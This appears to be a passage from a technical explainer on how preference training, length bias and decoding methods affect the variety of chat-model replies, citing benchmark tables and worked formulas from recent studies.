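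Strong subtraction also damages reasoning and grammar, which depend on predictable words and symbols. Sanchez and colleagues found that mild guidance improved accuracy on GSM8K but strong guidance reduced it, even though more solutions ended in a readable answer. Ding and colleagues kept α at 0.2 or below on GSM8K, compared with 0.6 for Qwen3-8B on encyclopedia text. Contrastive decoding did worse than beam search at summarisation when the subtracted model was a small summariser, because that model's most probable output is already good.

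The plausibility floor prevents only some of these errors. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds one to classifier-free guidance, so that a token with a very low probability under the prompt can't be chosen just because the prompt makes it much more likely than it would otherwise be. In the five-word example, a floor of one tenth would remove "keyboard" but keep "Ghent", which has 40 per cent of London's probability, so the wrong city would still be chosen.

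## Whether chat-trained models still give short, generic replies

Chat models now seldom answer an open question with "I don't know", but they often give nearly the same long answer every time someone asks it. In 2015, researchers gave chatbots a bonus for each word to make their replies longer. Replies grew longer with preference training, which raises the probability of replies that people or other models rate highly. By 2024, a widely used chatbot benchmark had to correct its results because its judge favoured models that gave longer replies.

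### Judges that prefer longer replies

In the translation test by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to prefer the longer of two equally good translations. A reward model trained on judgments with this bias will also favour length, so a chat model trained with it can easily earn a higher reward by writing more. To counter this, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a study of how to make chat models more varied, subtracts points for excessive length.

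Reply length can also affect training through the formula itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of replies, one of which judges preferred, and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. It uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so the number of tokens affects the result. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called SimPO that divides by the number of tokens to reduce this bias. Translation systems used the same division to counter short output.

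The benchmark AlpacaEval 2 calculates its length-controlled win rate with a logistic regression on the judge's choices between a model's replies and GPT-4's:

log-odds of a win = model's advantage + effect of the prompt's difficulty + b × length difference.

The benchmark then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose a model's advantage is −0.2 and the extra length of its replies adds 0.6. The judge prefers its replies 60 per cent of the time, but its length-controlled win rate is 45 per cent.

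The correction can change which training method looks better. Liao and colleagues report both rates for the open chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct after further training with several methods. CPO is another variant of DPO.

| Further training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| CPO | 28.8% | 23.8% |
| SimPO | 34.8% | 32.1% |

CPO has a higher raw win rate than DPO but a lower one after controlling for length. Across four starting models with 12 results each, the length-controlled win rate was higher than the raw rate in 37 of 48 cases, so most of these models probably wrote shorter replies than GPT-4 did, even after preference training.

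### The same reply every time

The generic replies of 2015 could fit many different messages. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports a different fault in Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, which gave the same answer each time a request was repeated. When asked six times for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time, and most of the replies also mentioned the book's themes or the lists that include it.

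None of these replies is short or would fit an unrelated prompt. The mutual information between prompt and reply would be high, so a score designed to detect replies like "I don't know" would miss the problem. Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades in 100 replies to "Name a shade of blue".

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) measures functional diversity, which is how many of five replies differ in a way that a user would care about. For a story, this means a different plot, tone or setting, and for advice it means a different view. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o's five replies included on average 1.40 functionally different ones for creative writing and 1.19 for advice.

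A language model does the counting, using a definition for each type of task. On 105 pairs of replies, the three judge models had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view of 11 people who had not seen the definitions. The correlation for word overlap was only 0.63.

### How rewards narrow long replies

Preference training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(α × reward) and rescales the results. Yerram and colleagues applied the same formula to reverse scoring. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 good replies, each with a probability of 0.1 per cent, and one has a reward 0.7 higher than the rest. With α = 10, its weight relative to each of the others grows by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, and its probability rises to 52 per cent. With α = 1, its probability rises only to 0.2 per cent. These probabilities would be the same if every reply were 300 words long.

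Annotators often prefer conventional replies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence that they favour replies with higher probability under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward learned from such judgments sharpens the base model's probabilities, much as ranking by likelihood does. Collecting more judgments of the same kind would not remove this effect.

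Even a reward for correct answers can narrow the output. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a 70 per cent probability to "yes" being the correct answer to a question. Answering "yes" 70 per cent of the time gives an expected accuracy of 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent, while always answering "yes" gives 70 per cent, so training for accuracy pushes the model towards a single answer.

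A long reply can involve few real choices. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens a model is really choosing between. Chat training sharply concentrates probability early in the reply, and the branching factor then shrinks further as the reply grows, as it also does in base models. If a model chose between two equally likely tokens at each of the first five steps and had only one option after that, a 200-token reply would have 2⁵ = 32 possible versions, while a three-token reply with ten options at each step would have 1,000.

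### Collision probability

Skobelev and colleagues measure sameness by collision probability, the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt match:

C = Σ_y p(y|x)².

The collision probability C is 1/N when there are N equally likely replies. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no survey question and a model says "yes" 90 per cent of the time, C is 0.5 for people and 0.82 for the model, a ratio of 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model's replies are less varied than people's.

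They tested four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples of real respondents' answers, every model's median ratio was within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to 1, but early fine-tuning, with little data, raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey before it came back down.

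Whole programs almost never match exactly, so the comparison on 2,647 programming problems used the average structural similarity between two solutions instead. Programs from both Gemma models were more alike than human ones, and programs from both Qwen models were more varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models towards the human level of similarity.

They also prove a limit on the difference between the human value, C(p), and the model's, C(q):

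|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

KL(p‖q) is the model's average extra log-loss on human replies, compared with a perfect model of those replies. A model that predicts human replies almost perfectly must therefore be about as varied as people. This limit is useful for a survey answer but not for a long chat reply. If a model loses an extra 0.01 per token over 200 tokens, the total is 2 and the limit is its square root, 1.41, which is uninformative because two collision probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

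The experiments are good evidence that imitating people can restore the variety found in human replies, at least in survey answers and short programs. They don't show that preference training would do the same, since it rewards the replies people like best instead of reproducing how often people give each one.

### Rewarding variety

*Forty Shades of Blue* adds variety to the reward itself, in a method called Mode-Conditioned Diversity Alignment (MoDA):

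1. Add a line such as "You are role 3" to the system prompt, and have the model write one reply to the user's prompt in each of six roles.
2. Score each reply with a reward model, and set a quality threshold from five replies that the original model wrote to the same prompt.
3. Give each reply that passes the threshold a bonus for its distance in meaning from the closest of the other five.
4. Raise the probability of replies that scored above the group's average. This is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO.

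The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without its hidden reasoning step. The first two columns measure how varied the replies to open-ended prompts are, using distance in meaning and a classifier trained to detect different replies. The last column gives average accuracy on seven general tests. DivPO is an earlier method that favours replies that are both good and rare.

| Model | Distance | Classifier | Accuracy |
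|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 0.400 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.410 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 0.472 | 73.2% |

Variety rose by 265 per cent when measured by distance in meaning, which is close to what the training rewarded, but by only 18 per cent when measured by the classifier. With hidden reasoning switched on, average accuracy rose by just one point, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90.3 to 83.9 per cent.

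On the book prompt, MoDA named a different book for each of the six roles, but four of the titles contain "Night" or "Midnight", and *The Night Fire*, a crime novel, is an odd choice for a book that often appears in top lists. MoDA also needs the role line to produce this variety, and is designed to behave like an ordinary chat model without it.

### When variety did not fall

Jain and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had preference training, another 1,000 steps of DPO or GRPO. They conclude that functional diversity does not necessarily collapse and sometimes increases, but their GRPO results are less reassuring. The table gives the average number of functionally different replies out of five, at a temperature of 1. The training prompts came from WildChat and UltraFeedback. The last column shows the results of training with an added reward for functional diversity.

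| Type of prompt | Before | GRPO, UltraFeedback | GRPO, WildChat | WildChat + diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 1.45 | 3.94 | 4.00 | 3.89 |
| Practical problems | 2.68 | 1.50 | 1.16 | 4.46 |
| Encyclopedia questions | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.04 | 4.00 |
| Creative writing | 2.51 | 2.58 | 1.67 | 4.36 |
| Advice and opinions | 1.78 | 1.51 | 1.36 | 3.32 |

Training on WildChat prompts reduced variety in all four open-ended categories but increased it on questions with one correct answer, where at most one of four different answers can be right. The diversity reward more than reversed the drop in the open-ended categories. However, GPT-4o judged diversity both in training and in this test, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4o counts as different.

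Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Two of GPT-4o's five replies to the same request for advice shared only about 29 per cent of their distinct words, so they would count as varied by wording, but the five usually gave the same advice. Averaging over tasks also hides differences. When every category except questions with one correct answer was weighted equally, the WildChat run lowered functional diversity only from 2.49 to 2.13, because small rises on checkable tasks partly offset large falls elsewhere.

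The choice of measure doesn't explain everything, since GRPO's effect on creative writing varied with the training prompts even under the same measure. Skobelev and colleagues also cite a study in which preference training made summaries less varied but had little effect on instruction-following. In another study, some families of models lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. The training objective, the data and the type of prompt probably matter at least as much as the measure. Only the collision study compares models with people, so only that study can show whether models' replies are more alike than people's.

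### Mutual information as a training objective

Several training methods maximise mutual information, but between different things.

| Method | Mutual information between |
|---|---|
| Adversarial information maximisation (2018) | message and reply |
| InfoPO (2025) | reply and preference label, given the prompt |
| RMiPO (2026) | prompt and reply, used only to adjust training |
| UpSkill (2026) | strategy number and reply, given the prompt |

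The 2018 method brought the 2015 objective into training. It rewards a chatbot when a reverse model q can guess the message from the reply, because

mutual information ≥ H(x) + average of log q(x|y),

and H(x), the entropy of the messages, doesn't depend on the chatbot. A second network tries to tell the chatbot's replies from human ones, which discourages unnatural text. In automatic and human evaluations, the replies became more informative and more varied. DialoGPT's habit of copying the user's message shows what can happen when training rewards the reverse score alone.

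Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, show that DPO already maximises an estimate of the mutual information between a reply and the label "preferred" or "rejected". They replace the estimate with another, which gives the loss

−log p(preferred reply|x) + p(rejected reply|x) / p₀(rejected reply|x),

where p₀ is the model before training. This slows the drop in the preferred reply's probability that often occurs under DPO. With Llama3-8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6 per cent, against 15.5 for DPO and 20.3 for SimPO. Those baselines match the raw rates that Liao and colleagues report, so longer replies may account for some of the gain.

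InfoPO's objective has no penalty for generic replies, so if annotators prefer one, training on that preference makes it more probable. Xiao and colleagues also prove that the loss encourages the model to concentrate on a few highly rated replies. This could make repeated replies to the same prompt more alike, but they report no measure of variety.

Liao and colleagues' method, RMiPO, uses the familiar log p(y|x) − log p(y), computed with the model that is being trained. They cite the 2015 work on generic replies and note that a raw log-probability mixes relevance with popularity. But they use the mutual information only to set a margin, the amount by which the preferred reply's score should exceed the other's:

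margin = m₁ + (m₂ − m₁) × e^(−max(0, D)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the smallest and largest margins allowed and D is the preferred reply's mutual information minus the rejected reply's. Suppose the margins range from 0 to 1. If the preferred reply is more specific to the prompt, with D = 2, the margin is 0.14. If it is more generic, so that D is negative, the margin is 1, and training pushes harder to make the generic reply more probable. The method therefore works against the aim of the 2015 score whenever judges prefer a generic reply.

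On Llama3-8B-Instruct, Liao and colleagues' method had a length-controlled win rate of 49.1 per cent, compared with 48.5 for the best competing method and 44.7 for SimPO. Its accuracy on a test of following precise instructions was 69.1 per cent with the mutual-information term and 67.6 without it. The main results do not include any measure of how varied or generic the replies are.

UpSkill is aimed directly at repeated replies. Its prompt includes a strategy number z, and training adds a reward of

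Σ_t [log p(y_t|x, z, y₁…y_{t−1}) − log p(y_t|x, y₁…y_{t−1})],

where the second probability is an average over all the strategy numbers. The reward is high when a reply is likely under its own number and unlikely under the others. The subtraction resembles the 2015 score, but it removes what is common to all replies to one prompt instead of what is common to all prompts.

Shah and colleagues use a rough formula to show why this matters when only one of k attempts has to succeed. If the attempts' successes have a correlation of ρ, the k attempts are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten attempts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones when the correlation is 0.5, and about 5.3 when it is 0.1.

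On school mathematics problems, UpSkill raised Qwen 2.5-7B's chance of getting at least one of several attempts right by an average of 3.4 per cent, without lowering its single-attempt accuracy. It also helped Llama 3.1-8B but hurt a smaller model that had already been trained heavily on mathematics.

### Reranking and repeated replies

Skobelev and colleagues, Jain and colleagues and *Forty Shades of Blue* measure how similar samples are to each other, but none tests whether mutual-information or noisy-channel reranking reduces that similarity. The reranking studies mostly compared a single chosen reply per message, and such comparisons can't show similarity across samples.

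Reranking might even make repeated replies more alike, because a fixed score selects the same top-scoring reply whenever it is among the candidates. Suppose a model answers "cerulean" to the prompt about shades of blue 5 per cent of the time, and that this reply has the highest mutual information with the prompt. With 16 sampled candidates, "cerulean" is among them, and is therefore chosen, 56 per cent of the time.
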